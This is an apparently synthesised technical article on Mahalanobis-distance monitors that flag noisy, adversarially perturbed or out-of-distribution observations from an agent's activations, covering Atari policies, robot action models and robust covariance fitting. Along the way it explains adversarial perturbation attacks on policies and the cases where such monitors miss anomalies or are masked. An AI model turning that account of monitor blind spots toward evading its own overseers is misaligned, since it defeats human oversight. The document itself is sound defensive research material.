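# Detecting contaminated observations from an agent's activations with the Mahalanobis distance

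## What the detector is and what it looks for

A Mahalanobis detector for a reinforcement learning agent is a small statistical monitor that runs beside a trained neural network. Each time the agent receives an observation, the monitor measures how far the network's internal activations lie from those that normal observations produce. If this distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The network needs no retraining. The detector is meant to catch observations on which the agent should not act as usual, such as a noisy camera image, a picture that an attacker has altered, or a scene unlike anything in the agent's training.

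### An agent, its observations and its network

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns to prefer actions that earn more reward in the long run. Atari video games are a standard test bed. In Pong, the agent slides a paddle up and down to return a ball, and it is rewarded for winning a point and penalized for losing one.

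An observation, written s, is what the agent's sensors deliver at one time step. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) builds each observation of the game Pong from the last four screen images. A single image would show where the ball is but not where it is going. The paper converts the images to greyscale, shrinks them to 84 by 84 pixels and rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1, so each observation contains 28,224 numbers.

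The observation can differ from the true state of the environment. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, uses separate notation for the environment's state and the agent's observation, which the agent receives with a probability that depends on the state. In Pong, the state includes the ball's actual position in the game's memory. Someone who tampers with the image can make the agent respond to a false position without moving the ball itself.

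The policy network turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. Its last layer computes a score for each action as a weighted sum of the activations of the layer before it, called the penultimate layer. The penultimate layer's activations for one observation are the features, written f(s). The standard Atari network has 512 of them.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) defines an agent's trajectory as a sequence of steps, each containing the observation, the action, the reward, the next observation and a flag for whether the episode has ended. The detector scores each observation separately, using only that observation's features.

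### Three kinds of contaminated observation

An observation is contaminated if noise, a fault or an attacker has altered it, or if it comes from another environment. The main example of the method is the detector in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which is designed to detect three kinds of contaminated observation.

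Random noise is the simplest kind of contamination. The experimenter adds an independent Gaussian error to every pixel or sensor reading, as a bad camera might. The error is untargeted, so most of it has no particular connection to the agent's next action.

An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change that an attacker computes in order to make the policy choose badly. Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which works out in one step how to change each pixel:

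$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big)$$

Here J is a loss that grows as the network lowers the probability of the action it currently ranks highest. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises this loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. With ε = 0.001, the change is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it disappears if the picture is saved in that format, but it can still make the policy miss the ball. When Huang and colleagues instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation in one Pong frame was a fake ball drawn below the real one.

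The remaining kind of contaminated observation is a scene from another environment, which the literature calls an out-of-distribution observation. An experimenter replaces some observations in a trajectory from one game with unaltered frames from a different game.

It is debatable how well these represent the problems an agent would face in practice. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) argued that frames from another game look so different that an ordinary image model could probably detect them. They also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can edit the observations directly and compute gradients through the agent's network. The objection about gradients is weaker, because Huang and colleagues found that an attacker can compute a perturbation on a separate policy trained for the same game and use it against the target.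 The objection about editing observations is harder to answer. An attacker would have to break into a robot's video feed or alter the scene itself, and Huang and colleagues only suggested that something like paint on a road might work.

### The distance, with a worked example

To say that an observation lies "far" from normal, the detector needs a description of normal. It gets one from reference data, the observations from which it learns. Suppose each reference point is a vector x of p numbers. The points have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each number on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, how much each pair of numbers varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new point x is

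$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

If each point is a single number, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With several numbers per point, the inverse covariance also corrects for the correlations among them.

Two dimensions are enough to see why the correction matters. Let both numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9, so that when one is high the other nearly always is too. The reference data form a long thin cloud along the rising diagonal. Working out the inverse gives

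$$d^2(x_1,x_2) = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}$$

The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both lie at a Euclidean distance of 2.12 from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.45/0.19, or about 2.4, for (1.5, 1.5) and 8.55/0.19, or 45, for (1.5, −1.5).

If the data are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which we can use to set a threshold. For p = 2, only 5% of normal points score above 5.99. The point (1.5, 1.5) scores well below that, and about 31% of normal points score higher than it. A point as extreme as (1.5, −1.5) would occur in normal data roughly twice in ten billion draws.

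Checking the two numbers separately would not have found this, because each is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, and about 13% of ordinary values are at least that far out. Only the combination (1.5, −1.5) is unusual. Mittag and colleagues include this type of fault, which they call a "correlation break", in their benchmark. They shuffle the values of some of an agent's sensors across time, each sensor separately. Each sensor's values are still plausible and occur with the right frequency, but they no longer fit with the other sensors' values. This might also happen if a software defect mixed up which signal came from which sensor.

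The same distance has a second form that makes the arithmetic easier to picture. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently of one another in the sense of zero correlation. If the variance along direction i is λᵢ and the new point lies yᵢ from the mean along it, then

$$d^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the rising diagonal and 0.1 across it. Both points have a squared displacement of 4.5, the first entirely along the diagonal and the second entirely across it. Dividing by the variance in each direction gives squared Mahalanobis distances of 4.5/1.9 ≈ 2.4 and 4.5/0.1 = 45, so a departure of a given size counts most where normal data vary least.

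### What changes when the data are activations

Classical outlier detection uses this distance to draw a boundary around a cloud of measurements and treats any point outside it as a suspected outlier. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions (2017)*, a survey of robust estimation, calls this boundary the "tolerance ellipse" and places it where the distance equals the square root of the 97.5% chi-squared quantile. The method works when the reference points are independent draws from one population, their cloud is roughly elliptical, and no outliers among them have stretched the ellipse. Robust estimates exist for data that contain such outliers.

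Activations recorded along a trajectory are not independent. Two successive Pong observations normally share three of their four images, so their features are similar. Ten thousand such activations therefore provide much less information about the mean and covariance than ten thousand independent ones would. A false alarm is also likely to be followed by another, because the next observation is nearly the same as the one that triggered it.

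Mittag and colleagues stress that a policy helps to generate its own future inputs, because each action affects what the agent observes next. What counts as normal therefore depends on the policy, a complication that does not arise with a collection of photographs. A strong Pong player may never meet certain positions that a weak one meets in every game, so those positions are abnormal for the strong player's detector even when the observations are uncorrupted. Müller and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives over a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the robot. The sensors may then be working perfectly, but the observations are still abnormal. A detector can therefore correctly flag a scene as unusual when the observation is not contaminated.

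The cloud of activations is also not an ellipse. In many networks, including the standard Atari one, the penultimate layer replaces every negative value with zero, so many features are exactly zero far more often than a Gaussian would allow. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a study of image classifiers, reports that the lengths of the feature vectors vary much more than the Gaussian model predicts. A threshold from the chi-squared table, whether 5.99 for two dimensions or the larger value for 512, therefore no longer guarantees a particular rate of false alarms. The distance may still rank strange observations above ordinary ones, but this has to be tested empirically.

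The detector also does not use the order of the observations. Müller and colleagues fairly described the method as basically a traditional anomaly detector applied to a dataset of feature vectors. If a slow connection starts to deliver each observation several steps late, every observation is still normal, so a detector that scores them singly cannot detect the delay, however badly the agent now plays.

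### Why activations and not pixels

The Mahalanobis distance can also be computed without activations. Mittag and colleagues apply it directly to the eight readings of a simulated moon lander, which include position, velocity and tilt. This is much harder with images. A covariance matrix for 28,224 pixels has about 398 million distinct entries to estimate, compared with about 131,000 for 512 features. Many pixels in an Atari game also never change, so their variance is zero and the matrix has no inverse.

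Using features is convenient, but a better reason to use them is that the size of a pixel change is a poor measure of harm. A change of 0.001 per pixel barely alters the image, yet it may still change the agent's action. The action scores are weighted sums of the features f(s), so an attack can change which action the policy prefers only by changing the features. The features may not have to move far, however, so a successful attack won't necessarily produce a large distance.

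A detector could instead watch only the action probabilities, one step further along the network, and raise an alarm when the policy seems undecided. Müller and colleagues describe an earlier detector that worked this way. But in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue that an image classifier can assign high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data. An input far from the boundary between two classes gets a confident answer even if it is also far from every training example, so the final scores lose information that the features keep.

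In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) examined which part of that information makes the method effective. They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and split its 512 features into directions ordered from highest to lowest variance. A simple classifier was right 94.1% of the time using only the first nine directions, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, it was right 20.5% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Although these 503 directions hardly matter to the classification, foreign and adversarial images spread out more widely than normal ones along them too. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it magnifies departures along these low-variance directions. The mechanism is the same as in the two-dimensional example, where the cloud is thin in some directions and abnormal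 inputs deviate along them. The finding concerns classifiers and would need separate confirmation in policy networks.

Using activations has drawbacks. The operator needs access to the inside of the network, which the maker of a commercial robot may refuse. According to *ActProbe* (2026), a study of failure detection for robots, the features of robot policies also mix the appearance of a scene with what the policy is doing in it. New wallpaper might therefore raise the distance even if the robot still performs its task well. The distance can also stay low when it should rise. Training often encourages a network to ignore information irrelevant to its task, and Müller and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has learned to disregard the landscape and so ignores the signs of a forest fire beside the road. If the network has discarded that information before the penultimate layer, no distance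 computed from f(s) can recover it.

### Where the idea comes from

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed the Mahalanobis distance while working on how to compare skulls by their measurements. These measurements are correlated, so simply adding up the differences counts much of the same difference several times. He defined the distance in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (Mahalanobis, 1936), and it became a standard tool for finding outliers in data with several variables.

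Reinforcement learning needed a detector because of adversarial attacks. Researchers had known for some years that tiny perturbations could fool image classifiers. In 2017, Huang and colleagues showed that the same technique works on a trained policy while it is playing. They ended their paper by calling for defences, including ways to detect adversarial inputs as they arrive.

Lee and colleagues supplied the statistical part a year later, though for classifiers. They fitted a Gaussian to the penultimate features of each class of image, with one covariance matrix shared by all the classes, and scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They justified this with a known result. If the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, then the probability of each class given the features is a softmax, the function most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities.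 Since the trained network ends in a softmax, they reasoned that its features might be Gaussian. But the converse doesn't hold, because other feature distributions can produce the same softmax, and Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared-covariance assumption implausible. The argument is even weaker for agents, because some policy networks learn to predict the value of each action and are trained without a softmax.

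Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to agents in a paper first posted in 2021. By the time the paper was published in 2024, the detector was called MDX. An agent's observations have no class labels, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the reference observations into action classes by the action the policy chose, and described what is normal for each class separately. They also added a version for contaminated reference data.

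The approach is still used, often in altered form. *ActProbe* lists the Mahalanobis distance on internal features among the simple statistics that already do well on some robot benchmarks. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses the distance to switch control of the machine, from moment to moment, between the learned policy and a second controller of a different type.

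## Collecting activations and modelling normal ones

Zhang and colleagues build their detector from a policy that has finished training, and they keep its weights fixed from then on. This is necessary because the mean and covariance describe the activations of that particular network. If training continued, a feature that had responded to the ball might start responding to the paddle, and the operator would have to collect new reference data and estimate the mean and covariance again.

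### From a trained policy to a score

The agent plays as usual. For each observation, the operator stores the 512 features f(s) and the action that the policy chose. In the August 2022 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues then reduce the 512 numbers to 50 by principal component analysis. This technique finds perpendicular directions in the data, ordered from the highest variance to the lowest, and describes each point by its position along the first few. If m is the mean of all the reference features and the columns of U are the first 50 directions, the reduced features are

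$$z(s) = U^{\top}\big(f(s)-m\big)$$

This step changes the score only by discarding directions. Keeping all 512 would leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the inverse covariance cancels any invertible linear change of coordinates.

The operator next sorts the reduced features into action classes. For each action c, with N_c reference observations, the mean and covariance are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,a_i=c} z(s_i), \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,a_i=c}\big(z(s_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(z(s_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

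where aᵢ is the action that the policy chose for observation sᵢ. A new observation goes through the same network and the same projection. The detector measures its distance to every action class and keeps the smallest:

$$D(s) = \min_c\;\big(z(s)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,\big(z(s)-\mu_c\big)$$

The method takes the minimum distance because a normal observation needs to resemble the normal observations for only one action. In Pong, the agent usually moves up when the ball is high and down when it is low. If these situations produce two separate clusters of features, the overall mean may lie between them, where no normal observation falls.

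Scoring takes very little computation. Projecting 512 features onto 50 directions takes 25,600 multiplications, and each action class adds about 2,500 more. The penultimate layer of the standard Atari network alone takes 1.6 million multiplications.

The same version of the paper tests the detector on agents that learned to play six Atari games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Half of the test observations are contaminated, so a detector that flagged all of them, or none, would be right 50% of the time. The 2024 journal version adds classical control problems and driving scenarios.

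Testing on equal numbers of clean and contaminated observations makes detectors easy to compare, but it overstates how often their alarms would be correct when contamination is rarer. If a detector catches 90% of contaminated observations and flags 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct on the balanced test set. If only one observation in a hundred is contaminated, about 15% are correct.

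### Why the features might be Gaussian

A mean and a covariance describe a Gaussian cloud completely, but they can describe other clouds badly. PPO agents with discrete actions have networks that end in a softmax, so the argument of Lee and colleagues for Gaussian features applies to them. It starts from Bayes' rule. Suppose the features in each class c are Gaussian with mean μ_c, that all classes have the same covariance Σ, and that class c occurs with frequency β_c. The probability of class c given the features f is then proportional to

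$$\beta_c\exp\Big(-\tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f+\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c\Big)$$

The first term in the exponent is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The remaining exponent for each class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as in a softmax layer.

The converse does not hold. If we multiply the density of every class by the same function h(f), rescale, and adjust the constants to match, the class probabilities are still a softmax with the same weights. The output layer therefore determines how the classes compare at a given f, but it puts almost no constraint on how common features like f are overall, which is the information a detector needs.

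Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support. Using a 34-layer image network and three datasets, they assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, by the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance. This was as accurate as the network's own softmax. The result supports the idea that the class means are well placed, but it is weak evidence about the edges of the clouds, which a detector depends on, because an image can be nearest to the right mean whether or not the cloud around that mean is Gaussian.

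Agents pose a further difficulty because an observation's label is the action the policy took, whereas an image of a cat is labelled "cat" by a person. A PPO agent normally samples its action from the probabilities its network computes, so two almost identical observations can end up in different action classes. Some actions are also redundant. Pong has six actions but only three distinct paddle movements, and there is no reason to expect the features to form separate clouds for two actions with the same effect.

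### One covariance or one per action

The shared covariance that Lee and colleagues used is an average over the classes:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,a_i=c}\big(z(s_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(z(s_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} = \sum_c\frac{N_c}{N}\,\Sigma_c$$

Zhang and colleagues gave each action class its own covariance. This is more flexible, but the softmax argument no longer applies. If the covariances differ, the term that cancelled above differs between classes, so the class probabilities depend on squares and products of the features. A softmax on the penultimate layer cannot reproduce those probabilities.

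The choice can matter a lot, as in this example with two reduced features and two actions that have equally many reference observations. "Up" has mean (2, 0), with variances 1 and 0.25. "Down" has mean (−2, 0), with variances 4 and 1. The two features are uncorrelated within each action. The shared covariance then has variances 2.5 and 0.625.

| New observation | Distance to "up" | Distance to "down" | Score with separate covariances | Score with a shared covariance |
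|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.8) | 16.96 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 6.78 |
| (2, 1.8) | 12.96 | 7.24 | 7.24 | 5.18 |

With an alarm threshold of 5.99, the detector with separate covariances flags only (2, 1.8), and the detector with a shared covariance flags only (0, 1.8). If the classes have these different shapes, separate covariances describe them better, because the shared covariance is too wide for "up" and too narrow for "down".

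The second row also reveals a side effect of taking the minimum. The point (2, 1.8) lies directly above the mean of "up", yet its score comes from "down", because "down" has the larger variances. A loosely spread class makes everything look near. A full Gaussian density would correct for this, since minus twice its logarithm is

$$d_c^2(s)+\log\det\Sigma_c+\text{constant}$$

and the second term grows as the class spreads out. With a shared covariance this term is the same for every class and makes no difference. With separate covariances, the smallest distance and the highest density can belong to different actions, so one action that the agent takes in very varied situations may hide anomalies that every other class would expose.

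The detector may not need action classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the distance of Lee and colleagues with a simpler one that ignores the classes and fits a single Gaussian to all the features. They tested how well each distance detected photographs of house numbers, using their ten-category network trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Both distances had an AUROC of 0.939.

The results agreed less closely in another of their tests, which combined the scores from several layers and measured performance on kinds of foreign image not used in tuning. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the distance with classes scored 0.965 on one foreign dataset and 0.984 on another, while the class-free distance scored 0.929 and 0.930. For a network trained on a similar dataset with 100 categories, the class-free distance was ahead by two to three points on both. These are image results, but they make the single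 Gaussian a sensible baseline for an agent. It uses all the reference data to estimate one covariance, and if separate action classes do not beat it on held-out observations, there is little reason to keep them.

### How many dimensions to keep

The same study gives reason to doubt the reduction to 50 dimensions. Kamoi and Kobayashi objected to the shared covariance because softmax networks tend to compare features by their angle, so each class stretches out from the origin in its own direction. They plotted this for a digit classifier with two features, where one ellipse shape could not fit all the classes. Since the distance still worked well with 512 features, they tested how much the low-variance directions contributed to its success.

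They computed the distance once from the nine directions with the highest variance, which held about 70% of the total, and once from the other 503. On the house numbers, the AUROC was 0.881 for the first nine directions, 0.941 for the rest, and 0.893 for the ordinary Euclidean distance. The nine directions were enough to classify the photographs, but they were slightly worse for detection than the Euclidean distance, and leaving them out did not lower the AUROC.

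By this account, principal component analysis discards much of the evidence because it keeps only the directions with the highest variance. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their detector mostly becomes more accurate as they keep more components. But the two findings are not the same. Keeping 50 directions in the image network would retain 41 beyond the leading nine, a much milder reduction than keeping only nine. A policy network may also spread its variance differently from an image classifier.

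An operator who keeps 50 components can detect some of the changes those components miss by using a second score, the squared length of the part of f(s) − m that lies outside the 50 directions. A large value shows that f(s) differs from m in a way that the reduced features cannot represent. The score weights all the discarded directions equally, without dividing by their variances, so it needs no further covariance.

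Keeping every activation would require too much data to estimate the covariance matrix. In p dimensions the matrix is symmetric, so it has p(p+1)/2 free entries.

| Dimensions | Free entries in one covariance | Free entries for 6 actions | Free entries for 18 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,275 | 7,650 | 22,950 |
| 512 | 131,328 | 787,968 | 2,363,904 |

Atari games have up to 18 actions. Each reference observation supplies p numbers, though many are nearly the same as those from the previous observation. A covariance estimated from N_c observations has an inverse only if N_c is at least p + 1, so each action needs at least 51 observations in 50 dimensions and 513 in 512.

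### Rare actions and unstable covariances

Having just enough observations for an inverse is not the same as having enough for a reliable distance. Suppose the reference data contain 10,000 observations and the policy chose one of the actions 1% of the time. That action class has 100 members. In 50 dimensions the covariance does have an inverse, but it fits those 100 points too closely. Even if the features were exactly Gaussian and the observations independent, the average squared distance of a new normal observation from the class would be

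$$p\Big(1+\frac{1}{n}\Big)\frac{n-1}{n-p-2} = 50\times1.01\times\frac{99}{48}\approx 104$$

where n is the number of class members, and the covariance has the usual divisor n − 1. The correct value is 50. The 100 reference points themselves average 49.5, so an operator who checked the fit on the reference data would see nothing wrong. With 1,000 members the average for new observations falls to 52.7. In 512 dimensions, it takes about 10,000 members to bring the excess down to a similar 5%.

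A clean observation that calls for a rare action can therefore set off an alarm merely because the action is rare, unless another action class lies close by. A driving agent, for example, brakes hard only occasionally, and a monitor that flags the agent every time it does so would do more harm than good.

The simplest remedy is to collect more examples of the rare action, if necessary by starting episodes in situations that require it. Sharing one covariance across classes also helps, because only the mean then has to be estimated separately for the rare class. A compromise is to estimate each class's covariance as a weighted average of its own matrix and the shared one, with more weight on the shared one when the class is small. Merging actions that have the same effect, as in Pong, has no drawback.

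The covariance estimate can also be unstable for large classes. Some units in the penultimate layer may never activate on the reference data, so their variance is zero and the full covariance matrix has no inverse. Other units vary only slightly. Because the distance divides by the variance, a direction that contains little besides rounding error can dominate the score.

The usual fix is to add a small constant ε to every variance before taking the inverse. For example, a displacement of 0.001 along a direction with variance 10⁻⁸ adds 100 to the squared distance without the constant, but only about 1 with ε = 10⁻⁶. A direction with variance 0.01 is practically unaffected. But ε has to be small compared with the variances of the low-variance directions that provide real evidence, or it removes the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over the Euclidean distance. Reducing the features to 50 components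 also avoids most of the instability, but it drops the low-variance directions altogether.

### Which layer, and whether to normalize

Lee and colleagues computed the distance at several depths of an image network and found that earlier layers often separated normal from abnormal images better than the penultimate layer did. This held for two of their foreign datasets and for one type of adversarial image. The penultimate layer is therefore a convenient source of features, but not necessarily the best one. Earlier layers are more likely to retain details that are irrelevant to the task.

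They combined the layers by taking a weighted sum of their distances, with the weights fitted by logistic regression on validation examples. On the same task of telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, this raised the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate from 54.5% to 91.5%. They also tried changing each image slightly to reduce its distance before scoring it, because this tends to reduce the distance more for normal images. With the penultimate layer alone, this raised the detection rate to 92.3%. Using both changes together raised it to 96.4%.

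For comparison, a detector that used the network's highest class probability caught 32.5%, and ODIN, an improved detector based on softmax confidence, caught 86.6%. The plain distance on the penultimate layer, the version closest to the detector for agents, caught far fewer than ODIN, and much of the method's reputation comes from the refinements added to it.

An agent could use them, but they require extra data and computation. Monitoring every layer means fitting a covariance for each, and setting the weights requires examples of both normal and abnormal observations, although Lee and colleagues found that they could tune their method without real foreign images. The nudge requires the monitor to compute a gradient and run the network again at every time step, which may be too slow for a robot.

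A cheaper change concerns the lengths of the feature vectors. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein divide each vector by its length before fitting the mean and covariance, and do the same with each new input:

$$\tilde f(s)=\frac{f(s)}{\lVert f(s)\rVert}$$

They report that dividing features by their length brings the features of image classifiers closer to the Gaussian model and makes detection more consistent across networks. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's picture. If each class is a streak running outwards from the origin, dividing by length collapses it into a compact cluster, and one covariance can describe several such clusters reasonably well.

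In an agent, however, the length of the activation vector may carry information. If the last layer predicts the value of each action, doubling every feature doubles all the predictions, apart from constant terms. The length can then reflect how well the game is going, and if a contaminated observation makes the agent predict far too high a value, the length might be the main sign of it. An operator can easily test this by fitting the model with and without normalization on the same reference data.

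### Policies without discrete actions

Many robot policies produce continuous movements rather than choosing from a list of actions, so the reference data can't be sorted by action class. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapted the distance to vision-language-action models, which take camera images, the robot's own position readings and a written instruction, and plan a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, and then the model makes a new one.

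Just before its last layer, such a model has a separate feature vector for each movement in the plan, called a token. Seligmann and colleagues fit one mean and one covariance for each of the H token positions. With f_j(s) for the features of position j, the score is

$$D(s)=\max_{j=1,\dots,H}\;\big(f_j(s)-\mu_j\big)^{\top}\big(\Sigma_j+\varepsilon I\big)^{-1}\big(f_j(s)-\mu_j\big)$$

with ε = 10⁻⁶. They take the largest distance, whereas Zhang and colleagues take the smallest. An observation in a game belongs to one action class, so resembling one is enough. A robot's plan includes every token position, and a single abnormal token is grounds for suspicion.

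The models generate movements by starting from random noise and refining it step by step, so the same observation gives different features on each run. To make the features depend only on the observation, they are always read at the first refinement step, with a single noise sample that is reused every time. This takes one extra pass through the network, which can run alongside the normal computation.

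The detector did markedly better on most of the robot tasks when each token position had its own mean and covariance than when all positions shared the same ones. On a kitchen task, for example, splitting the data by position raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 1.00 for one of the two robot models. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that movements further in the future are harder to predict and so need different features. Splitting by action class leaves little data for rare actions. Splitting by position avoids this problem because every observation supplies a vector for every position.

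The experiments used two models, X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion), on six physical tasks, with about 80 attempts per policy. The aim was to detect attempts that would fail, which differs from detecting contaminated observations because a robot can fail in a familiar scene or succeed in a strange one.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the distance alongside a consistency check, which measures how far each new plan departs from the unexecuted part of the previous one. The complete system, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either score is too high. For comparison, they used three earlier methods, each of which drew 32 samples per time step and was too slow to run live. The first measures how scattered the sampled plans are, the second compares successive sets of plans, and the third measures how poorly the plan fits the model's own training objective. The table gives the area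 under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | X-VLA: distance | X-VLA: consistency | X-VLA: best slow method | π0.5: distance | π0.5: consistency | π0.5: best slow method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
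| Stack T | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Random alarms would score roughly the share of attempts that fail, so scores are comparable within a row for the same model but not between tasks. The distance is worse than the consistency check at picking out failures. Averaged over the six tasks, it scores 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5, while the consistency check scores about 0.95 and 0.83. The choice of noise sample can also change the distance's score considerably. For π0.5 in the kitchen, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.82.

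The distance tends to give an earlier warning, though, because it can rise before the robot starts moving erratically. It was also better at catching a robot that kept repeating the same failed movement. In a large simulated benchmark, Seligmann and colleagues measured the fraction of the episode that passes before an alarm, averaged over different levels of precision, and counted a missed failure as a full episode. For X-VLA, this was 0.20 for the distance, 0.27 for the consistency check and 0.18 for the combination. For π0.5, the distance was slowest at 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the consistency check and 0.47 for the combination.

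More elaborate models of normal features brought little improvement. Seligmann and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with each of two neural networks trained to recognize familiar features. The networks' average precision-recall scores were 0.92 and 0.90 for X-VLA, and 0.73 and 0.76 for π0.5, close to those of the distance. Preparing the networks took 153 and 183 minutes. Preparing the distance took 70, and most of that time was spent running the policy over its training data. The complete VLA-FAIL system lengthened each planning step by 2.2% for X-VLA and 1.3% for π0.5.

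Even when the distance ranked failures well, an alarm based on it could miss most of them. When Seligmann and colleagues set the threshold from only 20 successful attempts, the distance caught 96% of X-VLA's failures in the drawer task but only 7% in the blocks task, even though its precision-recall score there was 0.83. They blame the small calibration set, in which one unusual success can raise the threshold sharply.

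Some failures go undetected at any threshold. A robot may confidently stop halfway through a task, or smoothly carry out the wrong instruction, while its features stay close to those in the training data, so the distance remains low.

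## Fitting the model when the reference data are contaminated

A mean and covariance describe normal observations only if the reference data are normal, and an operator often cannot be sure they are. A camera may have frozen for part of the recording, or someone may have recorded an episode with the wrong settings, and the operator is unlikely to check ten thousand frames by hand. Robust statistics provides estimates that can stay accurate when a minority of the data are contaminated, and a second version of the Atari detector uses them.

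### Masking and swamping

Take a single feature and ten reference observations. Eight are clean, with readings of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The other two are contaminated and both read 10. The ten readings together have a mean of 2 and a variance of 16.7, so the classical distance of the contaminated ones is

$$\frac{(10-2)^2}{16.7}\approx 3.83$$

With one feature, 5% of normal points score above 3.84, so a detector with that threshold misses both outliers. If we fit the model to only the eight clean readings, the mean is 0, the variance is 0.875, and the outliers' distance is 100/0.875, or about 114. (These variances divide by the number of points, as in the formula for Σ_c. Dividing by one less gives distances of 3.45 with the outliers in the fit and 100 without them.) The outliers increase the fitted covariance so much that their own distances look normal, which statisticians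 call masking.

Outliers that lie further away stretch the covariance further too. Suppose a share ε of the reference data consists of identical outliers, and let D² be their squared distance measured with the mean and covariance of the clean data. Their classical distance is then

$$d^2=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,D^2}{1+\varepsilon D^2}<\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

In the example ε is 0.2, so even a reading of a million would score less than 4. The threshold rises with the number of features, but this limit stays the same. With 50 features, the threshold that flags 5% of normal observations is 67.5. A cluster of identical outliers that makes up 10% of the reference data scores at most 9, while a clean observation scores about 50 on average. If the cluster makes up 1% of the data, the limit is 99, and the detector can still flag it if D² is above about 214. Above 1.5%, the detector can't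 flag the cluster however far away it is.

Contamination can also make clean observations look abnormal, which is known as swamping. Adding a second feature to the ten observations shows how. Among the clean eight, this feature also has mean 0 and variance 0.875, and it is uncorrelated with the first. Both outliers have a value of 0 on it, so including them adds two points but no spread, and the variance drops to 0.7. A new clean observation with values 0 and 2.2 has a distance of 5.5 when the model is fitted to the clean eight, which is under the two-feature threshold of 5.99. Fitting to all ten raises its distance to 7.2, so it is falsely flagged, while the two outliers still score 3.83 and are not flagged.

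The effect is small in any single direction but adds up over many. If the clean features are Gaussian in 50 dimensions, a distant cluster that makes up 10% of the reference data raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 12%.

*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, by Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, shows masking in real measurements of 13 constituents in 59 Italian wines. The classical distance flags none of the wines, but seven stand out clearly when the distance is computed from a robust fit.

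### Fitting the most compact part of the data

The robust fit in the wine example is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw (1984) proposed in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, a paper mostly about fitting lines. In one example, Rousseeuw scattered 30 points around a line of slope 1 and added a cluster of 20 bad points to one side. Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, gave a slope of −0.47, and the points furthest from its line were good ones. His method minimizes the median squared error instead, and it gave a slope of 0.97. Near the end of the paper, he extended the idea to estimating the mean and covariance of multivariate data. The MCD finds the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and uses their mean and covariance.

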